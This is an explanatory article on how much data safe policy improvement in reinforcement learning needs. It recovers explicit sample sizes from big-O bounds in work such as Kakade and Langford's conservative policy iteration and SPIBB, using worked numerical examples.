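# How much data safe reinforcement learning needs: big-O bounds and the sample sizes that guarantee improvement

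## What does it mean to guarantee that a new policy is better?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from experience which actions bring the most reward over time. Its uses include games, robotics, advertising and medical treatment. Many of these already have a working system, and replacing it with a worse one costs money or does harm. Safe policy improvement is the problem of using recorded data to find a replacement that is very probably no worse than the current system, or worse by at most a small agreed margin.

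Several methods come with a proof that they solve this problem given enough data. Kakade's 2003 doctoral thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, examined how much data a learning program must collect to succeed. Theorems usually give this amount as a rate of growth in big-O notation, which leaves out a constant factor, so readers have to go back to the proof to find an actual sample size.

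### A website that chooses adverts

A website might show each visitor either advert A or advert B on every page they open, for up to ten pages. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) worked on a problem like this in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, using real data from a Fortune 20 company.

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) defines it with a set of states (here, what the site knows about the visitor), a set of actions (the two adverts), and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action. The model also has a reward (1 for a click, 0 otherwise), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything relevant about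 the past.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The site's current policy might show A or B with probability 0.5 each, whoever the visitor is. A trajectory is the record of states, actions and rewards in one complete run, here one visitor's session. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps after the start multiplied by γ^t. If γ = 0.9 and the visitor clicks on the first and third pages, the return is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81.

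The largest possible return over ten pages is about 6.51. Thomas and colleagues rescale returns to run from 0 to 1, so this session's return becomes 1.81/6.51, or about 0.28. A policy's performance, written ρ, is its expected return, which is the average return over infinitely many visitors. Discounting also sets an effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter, equal to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9.

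The baseline policy is the one now in use, and the behaviour policy is the one that generated the data. On most websites they are the same. If an engineer proposes showing A with probability 0.8, that is the candidate policy, and someone has to decide whether to deploy it.

### The formal guarantee

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the requirement as

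Pr( ρ(new policy) ≥ ρ(baseline policy) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The failure probability δ is the largest chance of a bad outcome that the user will accept. The admissible loss ζ is how far below the baseline the new policy may fall before the outcome counts as bad. With δ = 0.05, ζ = 0.05 and a baseline performance of 0.30, the method may deliver a policy that performs below 0.25 at most one time in twenty. The guarantee therefore permits a "safe improvement" that is slightly worse than the baseline. Thomas and colleagues have the user set a minimum performance directly instead of choosing ζ, and a minimum of ρ(baseline) − ζ gives the same condition.

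The probability in the formula is over the data. If the whole procedure were repeated many times, with the method run on fresh trajectories each time, at most a fraction δ of the repetitions may produce a policy below the floor. Any particular policy either meets the floor or does not, and Thomas and colleagues point out that calling a policy safe describes one's belief given the data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) starts from a Bayesian variant, in which the data are fixed and the probability is over the environments that could have produced them.

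A method that never changes the baseline policy satisfies the formula. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues can keep the baseline in place by returning "No Solution Found". The guarantee therefore requires no data unless the user also wants the method to approve a new policy.

Many theorems concern a more ambitious target, a policy close to the best possible one. Steier (2026) surveys these results in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy comes within ε of optimal. Because the optimal policy is at least as good as any baseline, a policy within ζ of optimal is at worst ζ below the baseline. Laroche and colleagues use this step. A sample size for near-optimality can therefore also be used for safe improvement, though it may be larger than necessary, since beating a mediocre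 baseline can be much easier than approaching the optimum.

The guarantee assumes that the future resembles the past. Thomas and colleagues warn that it is only approximate if visitors' tastes change, and they note that advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day for this reason.

### What "safe" leaves out

Laroche and colleagues call safety in reinforcement learning "an overloaded term". In safe policy improvement, it means "unlikely to perform worse than the baseline", where performance is an average. A new policy that shows a few visitors something offensive can therefore still pass if total clicks do not fall.

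Other work uses "safe" to mean avoiding particular states or actions. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) presents SABRE, a method that under certain technical assumptions never takes an unsafe action, even while learning. It relies on an oracle, such as a human expert, to label actions as safe or unsafe. Galesloot and colleagues combine the two senses. Because safe policy improvement alone assumes that the baseline is safe, they add a shield that removes actions with too high a worst-case probability of leading to an unsafe state.

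### Six hundred trajectories

Sample complexity is the amount of data that a guarantee needs. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the minimum number of samples required to bring the error below a chosen threshold with high probability. Depending on the theorem, a sample may be a whole trajectory, a single transition (one state, action, reward and next state), or a transition from each state-action pair. For example, if the website has 50 states and 2 adverts, 600 samples per state-action pair come to 60,000 transitions. Collecting them takes 6,000 ten-page trajectories if the visits are spread perfectly evenly across the pairs, and more if they are not.

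The simplest sample size comes from Hoeffding's inequality. This is a concentration inequality, a bound on the probability that a sample average lies far from the true mean. For n independent returns between 0 and 1,

Pr( sample average − true mean ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

It follows from a more general inequality in the textbook by Agarwal and colleagues, in which each observation has a spread parameter σ. Any quantity confined to [0,1] has σ of at most 1/2, and substituting that value gives the exponent above. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n yields

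n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, n = ln(20)/(2 × 0.0025) = 2.996/0.005 = 599.1, so 600 trajectories suffice.

Suppose the site knows from long use that the baseline's performance is 0.30, and it accepts a shortfall of ζ = 0.05. It lets the candidate policy serve 600 visitors, averages their returns, and approves the candidate if the average is at least 0.30. Approval is a mistake if the candidate's true performance is below 0.25. For that to happen, the average must exceed the true performance by more than 0.05, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of this is at most 5%.

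The 600 trajectories protect against approving a bad policy, but they do much less to ensure that a good one is approved. A candidate whose true performance is exactly 0.30 passes only about half the time.

The formula reacts very differently to its two inputs. These are the trajectories it gives for several settings:

| Accuracy ε | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 922 | 1,382 |
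| 0.025 | 2,397 | 3,685 | 5,527 |
| 0.01 | 14,979 | 23,026 | 34,539 |

Making the failure probability fifty times smaller little more than doubles the data, while making the accuracy five times finer multiplies it by 25.

### Several candidates, and old data

In practice, engineers rarely test only one candidate policy. The union bound is the rule that the probability of at least one of several failures is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the site tests two candidates, each with a 5% chance of wrongful approval, the chance of wrongly approving at least one is at most 10%.

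To keep the total failure probability at 5% over 100 candidates, the site allows each test a failure probability δ of 0.0005. Hoeffding's inequality then requires 1,521 trajectories per candidate instead of 600. The increase is modest because the requirement grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. Galesloot and colleagues divide their failure probability in the same way among all the transition probabilities they estimate. Thomas and colleagues avoid dividing it by using a fifth of the trajectories to pick one candidate and the rest for a single test, so a test on 600 trajectories requires collecting 750.

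The site may also be unwilling to let an unproven candidate serve anyone. Importance sampling can still estimate the candidate's return by reweighting data collected under the behaviour policy. The behaviour policy shows advert A with probability 0.5 and the candidate would show it with probability 0.8, so a one-page visit with advert A gets weight 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A visit with advert B gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

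For a longer trajectory, the weight is the product of these ratios over all its steps. The weighted returns average out to the candidate's true performance, provided the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action the candidate might take. But weighting widens the range of returns. A one-page return now lies between 0 and 1.6, and because the sample size required by Hoeffding's inequality grows with the square of the range, it rises from 600 trajectories to 1,534. With many pages per visit, the weights can grow much larger.

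### What big-O keeps and what it drops

Chen and colleagues give the standard definition of big-O, in which a quantity f is O(g) if there is a universal constant C such that f ≤ C × g for all parameter values. Õ, read "O-tilde", also leaves out logarithmic factors. The Hoeffding sample size is O(log(1/δ)/ε²), with a constant of 1/2.

At ε = δ = 0.05, the expression log(1/δ)/ε² equals about 1,198. With a constant of 1/2, the requirement is about 600 trajectories, and with a constant of 500 it is about 600,000. Big-O notation omits the constant, so the stated bound is the same in both cases. A site that can spare 1,000 visitors a day for the trial, one trajectory each, would collect 600 trajectories in less than a day but need about twenty months to collect 600,000.

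Halving ε quadruples the bound whatever the constant, because the constant cancels in the ratio of the two requirements. Steier uses this kind of scaling to compare results across very different settings. For a problem with finitely many states and actions, the best rate grows with the cube of the number of steps per episode, H³, while a well-known result for problems with linear structure grows as H⁴. Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the first requirement by 1,000 and the second by 10,000. This comparison helps a theorist decide which proof to improve, or an engineer foresee which method will scale poorly to long tasks. It does not show which method needs less data at H = 100, because if the constant for the H³ method were 1,000 times larger, its requirement would be the larger one until H reached 1,000.

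*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies learning with a penalty for straying from a reference policy. In simulations on a small test problem, the error stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted rate for sample sizes from 100 to 30 million, but the constants were far smaller than those in the theorem.

Constants in proofs can be very large. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) tracks them explicitly, without trying to minimise them, and one is about 14,220. The paper also calculates that, on one of its test problems, another bound falls below the reference policy's own loss only at a sample size n of about 32 million. With less data, the bound cannot rule out that the learned policy is worse than the reference policy.

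Deciding whether to deploy a policy requires this kind of number. Steier gives the example of a treatment policy learned from hospital records, which nobody should deploy without quantified confidence that it improves on current practice. The hospital has a fixed number of records and has to know whether they are enough. Thomas and colleagues make the same complaint about conservative policy iteration, an earlier algorithm with a proof of steady improvement. They say its analysis shows how the method scales but gives the sample size in big-O notation, so it was never a practical guarantee.

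### A current example

Results still commonly take this form. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, propose a method that learns from a fixed dataset, first reducing a safety cost and then raising reward. "Safe" here has yet another meaning, that the expected total cost stays under a budget. Their theorem puts the number of samples sufficient to come within ε of both the cost budget and the best achievable return at

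N = Õ( (T⁴/ε²) × max{ c² C₁ d L, r² C₂ d L } ).

N is the number of transitions in the dataset. T is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). c and r are the largest cost and reward in one step, and d and L are the number of parameters and layers in the neural network. C₁ and C₂ measure how far the learned policies stray from the situations the dataset covers, and the best possible value is 1.

The statement does little to determine how much data is needed, as a numerical example shows. Yang and colleagues use γ = 0.995 in their experiments, so T = 200 and T⁴ is 1.6 billion. If costs and rewards are at most 1 per step, totals are at most 200, and ε = 10 is 5% of that range. With this ε, perfect coverage, and a small three-layer network with 20,000 parameters, the factors given in the statement multiply to about 960 billion transitions.

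That product is not a sample size, because the constant in front of it could be 0.001 or 1,000. The tilde also hides both logarithms in the term d L log(d) + log(1/δ), which appears in the theorem's intermediate steps. For this network log(d) is about 9.9, so leaving it out hides a factor of about ten. The failure probability hardly matters, since at δ = 0.05 it adds 3 to a term of about 594,000. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage coefficients may be hard to estimate in practice and that their measure of the network's complexity may be loose for deep networks.

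## How is a sample size recovered from a big-O bound?

The constants missing from a big-O bound are usually still in its proof. Recovering the sample size means following the proof line by line, keeping those constants, and solving for the amount of data. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) is a good paper to practise on. It introduced conservative policy iteration, an algorithm that changes a policy in many small steps and, with probability at least 1 − δ, improves it at every step. The statistical part of the proof needs only Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound.

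### Small steps away from the current policy

The obvious way to improve a policy is to estimate the value of each action in each state and then always take the action with the highest estimate, which is called a greedy update. This never lowers performance if the estimates are exact, but errors in them can make performance fall. The standard guarantee, which Kakade and Langford quote, is that performance falls by no more than 2γe/(1 − γ), where e is the largest error in the estimated value of any state. With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the guarantee allows a fall of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

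Conservative policy iteration moves only part of the way. If π is the current policy and π′ is the greedy one, the new policy is the mixture

π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′,

where the step size α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the website's current policy shows advert A with probability 0.5, and π′ always shows A to returning visitors. With α = 0.1, the new policy shows A to returning visitors with probability 0.55.

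Kakade and Langford use advantages to decide whether the mixture is an improvement. The advantage of an action in a state is the performance from taking that action once and then following the current policy π, minus the performance from following π throughout. The policy advantage A of π′ is the average advantage of the actions π′ would choose in the states that π visits, with later visits discounted. If A is positive, π′ chooses better actions than π on average in those states.

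Kakade and Langford use two conventions that affect the numbers. They multiply the expected return by (1 − γ), so performance runs from 0 to R, the largest reward in one step. They also measure performance from a "restart distribution", a user-chosen distribution over starting states, and recommend a fairly uniform one so that the data include states the current policy rarely reaches. The improvement guarantee applies to that distribution, and they acknowledge that performance from the real starting states may not rise with every update. To get a guarantee for its actual visitors, a website has to restart from the states in which those visitors arrive.

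The difficulty with A is that it describes the states visited by the old policy, while the new policy may visit others. Kakade and Langford's improvement theorem limits the resulting damage:

ρ(π_new) − ρ(π) ≥ (α/(1 − γ)) × ( A − 2αγM/(1 − γ(1 − α)) ).

Here M is the largest absolute value of the average advantage of π′ in any single state. The term with A would be the gain if the visited states stayed the same. The term with M is a penalty for the change in visited states. It has an extra factor of α, so it shrinks faster than the gain as the step gets smaller.

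The new policy is a mixture that, at each step, follows π′ with probability α and π otherwise. Until it first follows π′, it visits states exactly as π would. The probability that it has followed π′ at least once after t steps is 1 − (1 − α)^t. Once it has followed π′, the proof assumes the worst case, a drop of 2M in the average advantage. The penalty is the discounted sum of these losses over all steps, each weighted by the probability that π′ has been followed by then.

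In his thesis, Kakade uses a two-state example to show that the theorem cannot be tightened in general. In a version with rewards between 0 and 1, staying in state 1 gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and leaving for state 2 gives a reward of 1 once. State 2 has no exit, and its two actions give rewards of 0.5 and 0 per step. The current policy stays in state 1 and would take the 0.5 action in state 2, so its performance is 0.5. The policy π′ leaves state 1, which is a good choice, but then takes the action that gives no reward.

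With γ = 0.9, the policy advantage of π′ is 0.05, because the current policy never visits state 2 and its data don't include the bad choice there. Switching to π′ completely lowers performance from 0.5 to 0.1, which matches the theorem's value of 10 × (0.05 − 0.09) = −0.4. Mixing in less than about 11% of π′ improves performance, and the best mixture, about 4.6%, raises it by 0.0095.

### The step size and the guaranteed gain

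The user does not know M, so Kakade and Langford replace it with its largest possible value, R. They also drop the factor γ from the penalty and reduce its denominator to 1 − γ, both of which make the bound weaker but simpler:

ρ(π_new) − ρ(π) ≥ (α/(1 − γ)) × ( A − 2αR/(1 − γ) ).

The right-hand side is largest when α = (1 − γ)A/4R, and substituting this step size gives a guaranteed gain of A²/8R.

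In the two-state example, this simplified formula sets α at 0.00125 and guarantees a gain of 0.0003, about a thirtieth of what the best mixture achieves. Most of the shortfall comes from replacing M (0.05) with R (1). Kakade suggests trying several step sizes in practice, since the worst case is unlikely, but checking that a larger step is safe would take data that the formula does not include.

### From an error tolerance to a number of trajectories

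In practice A is unknown too, and the algorithm has to estimate it. The user sets a tolerance ε, and the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Obtain π′ from a subroutine, the greedy policy chooser, which returns a policy whose policy advantage is within ε of the largest available.
2. Collect k trajectories and compute an estimate Â of the policy advantage, accurate to within ε/3.
3. If Â is below 2ε/3, stop and return the current policy.
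4. Otherwise, update the policy with step size (1 − γ)(Â − ε/3)/4R, and go back to the beginning.

The tolerance ε limits the number of updates. An update happens only if Â is at least 2ε/3. If the estimate is accurate, the true policy advantage is at least Â − ε/3, which is at least ε/3. Each update therefore raises performance by at least (ε/3)²/8R = ε²/72R. Performance cannot exceed R, so there can be at most 72R²/ε² updates. With R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the guaranteed gain is about 0.00014 per update and the maximum is 7,200 updates. If the baseline already performs at 0.30, performance can rise by at most 0.70, so the maximum falls to 5,040.

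To find k, one has to know what a single trajectory contributes. The run begins in a state drawn from the restart distribution and follows π, and at each step the algorithm selects the current state with probability 1 − γ. In the selected state it takes an action a uniformly at random, then follows π again and records the return Q̂, scaled to lie between 0 and R. The trajectory's estimate of the policy advantage is

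x = n_a × Q̂ × (π′(a) − π(a)),

where n_a is the number of actions and the two probabilities are those of action a in the selected state. The factor n_a is an importance sampling weight, since the random choice picks each action with probability 1/n_a. It also stretches the range of x, which runs from −n_a R to n_a R.

Real trajectories have to end, and cutting off the later rewards biases the estimate. Kakade and Langford run each trajectory long enough to keep this bias below ε/6. That uses half of the ε/3 tolerance and leaves Δ = ε/6 for random error. For k samples with this range, Hoeffding's inequality gives

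Pr( random error > Δ ) ≤ 2 exp( −kΔ²/(2n_a²R²) ).

Substituting Δ = ε/6 turns the exponent into −kε²/(72n_a²R²). The estimate has to be accurate at every update, so the union bound multiplies the probability by the maximum number of updates:

(72R²/ε²) × 2 exp( −kε²/(72n_a²R²) ) ≤ δ.

The number 72 appears twice by coincidence, as 8 × 9 in the number of updates and as 2 × 36 in the exponent. Solving for k gives the sample size:

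k ≥ (72n_a²R²/ε²) × ln( 144R²/(ε²δ) ).

For R = 1, four actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 115,200 and the logarithm is ln(288,000) = 12.57, so the algorithm needs about 1.45 million trajectories per update. That adds up to about 10.4 billion trajectories if it makes all 7,200 updates.

The length of a trajectory depends on γ. With γ = 0.9, a trajectory takes nine steps on average to reach the selected state, and another 39 steps are enough to keep the bias below ε/6. At an average of 48 transitions each, 10.4 billion trajectories amount to about 500 billion transitions. The algorithm cannot take them from old records, because every update changes the policy and requires a new batch collected with the updated policy.

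Kakade and Langford state the requirement per update as O((R²/ε²) log(R²/(δε²))). Substituting numbers into that expression and ignoring the O gives 760 trajectories. The table shows what accounts for the rest of the required sample size.

| What is included | Multiplies the total by | Trajectories per update |
|---|---|---|
| Expression inside the O | – | 760 |
| Constant in front | 72 | 54,700 |
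| Number of actions squared, n_a² | 16 | 876,000 |
| Constant inside the logarithm | 1.65 | 1,448,000 |

The factor n_a² depends on the number of actions. Kakade and Langford include it when they first give the growth rate for a single estimate, but leave it out of the statement for the whole algorithm. Treating it as a constant is legitimate if the number of actions is fixed, but leaving it out hides a factor of 16 here.

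In the paper's LaTeX source, the exponent contains 36 where the substitution gives 72, perhaps because the 2 in Hoeffding's inequality was dropped. The published version may differ from the source. The factor of 2 does not change the big-O bound.

Using 36 in the formula would give 724,000 trajectories per update, half the correct number. With that many trajectories, the correct upper bound on the failure probability is about 27 instead of 0.05, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

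### What 10 billion trajectories guarantee

Conservative policy iteration uses 1.45 million trajectories per update to guarantee that, with probability at least 0.95, every update improves performance from the restart distribution. Measuring a new policy's performance directly to within 0.00014 would take about 78 million trajectories by the simple Hoeffding formula. Conservative policy iteration needs fewer because it estimates the policy advantage, which is much larger than the gain in performance, and uses the theorem to infer that small gain.

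The sample size k also does not depend on the number of states. Estimating a policy advantage takes the same number of trajectories for a website that distinguishes 50 kinds of visitor as for one that distinguishes 50 million. Kakade and Langford present this as a main attraction of the method, since many realistic problems have too many states to visit each one.

The guarantee about the final policy is much weaker. When the algorithm stops, no available policy has a policy advantage of 2ε = 0.2 or more. To bound the final policy's distance from optimal, Kakade and Langford multiply 2ε by 1/(1 − γ) and by a mismatch coefficient. The coefficient is the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the optimal policy visits a state and how often the final policy does. It is at least 1, so with γ = 0.9 the bound is at least 0.2 × 10 = 2. Performance is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, so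 this bound is vacuous as well.

Guaranteeing a policy within 0.05 of optimal requires an ε of 0.0025, even with a perfect mismatch coefficient of 1. The number of updates and the number of trajectories per update both grow as 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The total is about 4 × 10¹⁶ trajectories.

### The part that stayed in big-O

Thomas and colleagues, who objected to the big-O notation in this analysis, count m + k trajectories for each policy change: m to choose π′ and k to estimate the policy advantage. The value of k follows from Kakade and Langford's appendix, but Thomas and colleagues found only a big-O statement for m, in Lemma 7.3.4 of Kakade's thesis.

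They tested the requirement on a 4 × 4 gridworld, where the program moves up, down, left or right for at most ten steps. A single change of policy needed more than 1,400 trajectories, the most their plot covers. They give no exact figure, but the formula for k explains the result. For one change, without the union bound over later updates, k is (72 × 16/ε²) × ln(2/0.05), or about 4,250/ε². The policy advantage can never exceed 1 on this scale, so ε = 1 is an extremely loose tolerance, yet it requires about 4,250 trajectories. With ε = 0.1, the number is about 425,000.

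This finding is about the sample size that the proof requires. An implementation might still improve the gridworld policy reliably with far fewer trajectories, but the improvement would not be guaranteed.

Kakade and Langford do not address how much data the greedy policy chooser needs. Kakade's thesis does, and the proof of the lemma relies on the same tools as before, which makes it possible to rebuild the constant. The chooser collects m trajectories, uses them to estimate the value of every policy in some class Π, and returns the policy with the highest estimate. Since it picks the winner after seeing the data, a lucky overestimate for any one policy could mislead it. The union bound therefore has to cover the whole class. With samples between 0 and n_a R, Hoeffding's inequality gives

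m ≥ (n_a²R²/(2Δ²)) × ln( 2|Π|/δ ),

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. If every estimate is within ε/2 of the truth, the winner is within ε of the best. Reserving half of that for bias, as in the calculation of k, leaves Δ = ε/4 and turns the first factor into 8n_a²R²/ε².

The gridworld has 15 squares on which the program must choose among four moves, so there are 4¹⁵, or about 1.07 billion, policies that always make the same move on the same square. The natural logarithm of that number is only 20.8. If we divide the failure probability of 0.05 equally between choosing and estimating, and then among all 7,200 updates, choosing π′ takes 436,000 trajectories per update and k rises slightly to 1.53 million. The total is 1.96 million trajectories per update, or about 14 billion for the whole run.

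A neural network represents a richer class of policies. With 20,000 parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, it can represent up to 2^640,000 different policies, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 444,000. The chooser would then need 5.7 billion trajectories per update, nearly 4,000 times as many as the estimation step.

Counting policies this way is crude because many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. For infinite policy classes with two actions, Kakade replaces the count with the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different decision patterns a class can produce. With either measure, the unstated part of the requirement can be a small share of the total or nearly all of it. In the gridworld, it also makes the requirement depend on the number of states again, since ln(4¹⁵) is 15 × ln 4 and each extra square adds another ln 4.

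### A better rate with larger constants

The total data for conservative policy iteration grows as 1/ε⁴, because the number of updates and the data per update each grow as 1/ε². *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration* (Agarwal, Bullins and Singh, 2022) reduced this to 1/ε³. Its algorithm carries a weighted running estimate from one update to the next and adds a correction for the change in policy, so each update needs only three new trajectories instead of a full batch.

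Agarwal, Bullins and Singh hide the number of actions and the effective horizon in the Õ of their main theorem. Their appendix restores them as a factor of n_a³/(1 − γ)⁶, which is 64 million for four actions and γ = 0.9. Much of this factor comes from using different units. They do not rescale returns, and they define ε so that a policy advantage of 0.2 on Kakade and Langford's scale becomes 0.2/(1 − γ)² = 20 on theirs. Dividing 64 million by 20³ leaves 8,000, and the effective horizon cancels out when the advantage is measured on Kakade and Langford's scale.

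The appendix also lists explicit conditions on the step size and the number of updates, which are enough to calculate a full sample size. For the gridworld's 4¹⁵ policies, with δ = 0.05 and the same final tolerance of 0.2, these conditions hold after about 290 billion updates, or 880 billion trajectories. The original algorithm has a worse rate but needs only 14 billion trajectories, about sixty times fewer.

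The variance-reduced algorithm needs less data only once the tolerance is about fifty times smaller, near 0.004, because its total grows as 1/ε³ and the other algorithm's as 1/ε⁴. At that tolerance, each algorithm needs more than 10¹⁷ trajectories. This comparison is between two proofs, neither written to keep the constants small, and it doesn't establish which algorithm learns faster in practice.

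A technique in the newer paper would reduce the original data requirement. Agarwal, Bullins and Singh end each run at a random step, chosen so that the estimate is unbiased. With such samples, the estimation step in conservative policy iteration could use its whole tolerance of ε/3 for random error. This would double the permitted random error and cut the data needed to a quarter, so k would fall from 1.45 million to about 362,000 trajectories per update.

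### A checklist for other proofs

The same approach works for most sample complexity proofs, and five things are worth checking each time.

1. **Range and normalisation of returns.** The symbol ε can stand for very different accuracies. In Kakade's thesis, the target is a policy advantage below ε(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.9 his ε = 0.1 corresponds to 0.01 in the formulas above. Overlooking this would make the total too small by a factor of at least 10,000. Converting between conventions can also expose mistakes. The textbook by Agarwal and colleagues lets returns run up to 1/(1 − γ), and its 2022 draft gives a maximum of 8γ/ε² updates when the policy advantage is known exactly. A tolerance of 0.1 on the normalised scale is 1 in the textbook's units, so this comes to about 7 updates. Kakade and Langford's guaranteed gain of A²/8R implies 800. Dividing the textbook's own range of returns by its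 own guaranteed gain gives 8γ/((1 − γ)²ε²), or 720, which agrees with the older paper up to the factor γ.

2. **Logarithms.** The base matters once the constant does. Using a base-10 logarithm in the formula for k would give 629,000 trajectories instead of 1.45 million. The contents of the logarithm matter less, but the logarithm as a whole, which Õ hides, is a factor of 12.57 in this example.

3. **How δ is split.** A failure probability may apply to one update or to the whole run. Covering all 7,200 updates raises k from 425,000 to 1.45 million. The repeated version of Thomas and colleagues' algorithm has a guarantee for each proposed policy separately, so at δ = 0.05 the union bound reaches 1 after twenty proposals.

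4. **Dropped variables.** The place to look is the last line of the proof before the O appears. If the website had 100 adverts instead of four actions, the missing n_a² would raise k to about 905 million trajectories. The effective horizon can disappear in a similar way. It does not appear in k, but with γ = 0.99 each trajectory averages about 507 transitions instead of 48.

5. **Data needed by subroutines.** Words such as "oracle", "chooser" and "assume access to" often mark a cost that the theorem leaves out. The cost is not always data. The variance-reduced algorithm assumes an oracle that finds the best policy for a dataset it already has, which takes computation but no new trajectories. Kakade and Langford's greedy policy chooser has to be supplied with trajectories of its own.

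## How much data do bounds with explicit constants ask for?

A hospital that has only old treatment records cannot use conservative policy iteration, nor can a website that won't let an unproven policy serve visitors. Other methods improve a policy from a fixed dataset, and their theorems give the required sample size with explicit constants. For a problem with 100 states, the guarantees require between 16 million and 100 million samples per state-action pair. Experiments with the same methods have used thresholds as low as three samples per pair.

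### From counts to a guarantee

These methods first estimate a model of the environment by counting how often each state-action pair occurs in the data and how often each next state follows it. Laroche and colleagues use a 5 × 5 gridworld in which a move goes the intended way with probability 0.75, the opposite way with probability 0.05, and to each side with probability 0.10. Suppose the data contain 20 attempts to move right from one square, of which 13 succeed, 2 go backwards, 3 slip to one side and 2 to the other. The estimated probabilities are 0.65, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.10. A planning algorithm then computes the best policy for the estimated model.

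Whether that policy is also good in reality depends on the errors in the model. The error of one estimated distribution is its L1 distance from the true one, which is the sum of the absolute differences. In the example this is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.20, and the largest possible value is 2. An inequality that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003 limits this distance after N samples of a pair:

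Pr( L1 distance ≥ e ) ≤ 2^|S| × exp(−Ne²/2),

where |S| is the number of states.

The factor 2^|S| comes from a union bound over all 2^|S| sets of next states. The L1 distance is twice the largest error in the probability of any such set. In the example, the worst set contains the opposite square and the first side square, and has an estimated probability of 0.25 and a true probability of 0.15. For a single set, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error of e/2 or more to exp(−Ne²/2). *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) gives the same argument for the frequencies with which a policy visits each state-action pair.

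The inequality has to hold for every pair at once. With |A| actions there are |S||A| pairs, so a second union bound multiplies the failure probability by |S||A|. A further factor of 2 leaves half of δ for errors in the estimated rewards. Solving for the error gives

e = √( (2/N) × ln( 2|S||A|2^|S|/δ ) ).

The last step carries this error into the value of a policy. At a single step, an L1 error of e changes the expected value of the next state by at most e × Vmax, where Vmax is the largest absolute value of a return. The same error can recur at every later step, and with discounting these steps add up to the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Laroche and colleagues allow the same amount again for errors in the rewards, so the model's estimate of any policy's performance is within 2eVmax/(1 − γ) of the truth. Comparing a new policy with the baseline involves two such estimates, which doubles the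 possible error to 4eVmax/(1 − γ). Setting this equal to the admissible loss ζ and solving for N yields

N = ( 32Vmax² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) ) × ln( 2|S||A|2^|S|/δ ).

The 32 is 2 × 4², and the effective horizon appears squared because N sits under a square root in the error.

In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) work through a case with 100 states, 4 actions, Vmax = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = ζ = 0.1. In their bound, the factor multiplying the logarithm is 1.28 million. The logarithm is 78.3, of which 69.3 comes from the 2^|S| term. The bound therefore requires about 100 million samples per state-action pair, or 40 billion transitions if the data cover all 400 pairs evenly.

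The website from the first section, with 50 states, 2 adverts, γ = 0.9 and δ = ζ = 0.05, would need 55 million samples per pair. That is 5.5 billion transitions, or 550 million ten-page trajectories. The simple Hoeffding test needed 600 trajectories, but it evaluates only one candidate policy. An accurate model gives accurate values for every possible policy, so the planning algorithm can search all of them without more data.

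### Eight or thirty-two

Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow proved an earlier version of this result in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016). Their threshold has the same form, with 8 instead of 32, so it is 25 million samples per state-action pair in the 100-state case. Once every pair reaches the threshold, the best policy in the estimated model is within ζ of optimal in the real environment, and therefore at most ζ worse than the baseline.

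The two thresholds differ by a factor of four because one allows for reward errors, which doubles the total error and so quadruples N. Petrik and colleagues assume the rewards are known, but Laroche and colleagues estimate them. Their method can also combine several steps into one decision, so the reward for a single decision may be as large as Vmax. Laroche and colleagues suspect the extra factor of 2 in the error is unnecessary but have not proved it.

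Requiring every pair to reach the threshold is a bigger obstacle than the constant. A good baseline policy takes some actions very rarely, so even a large dataset may contain only one or two examples of them. According to Simão and colleagues, the smallest count is almost always zero even on very small tasks. The L1 error for an unseen pair can be anything up to 2, the largest possible value, which makes the guarantee vacuous.

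### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues deal with this in a method called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB. The user chooses a threshold, N∧. For any state-action pair with fewer than N∧ samples, the new policy copies the baseline's probability. In each state, the remaining probability all goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough data. Their appendix gives an example for a single state:

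| Action | Estimated value | Enough data? | Baseline policy | SPIBB policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | yes | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |

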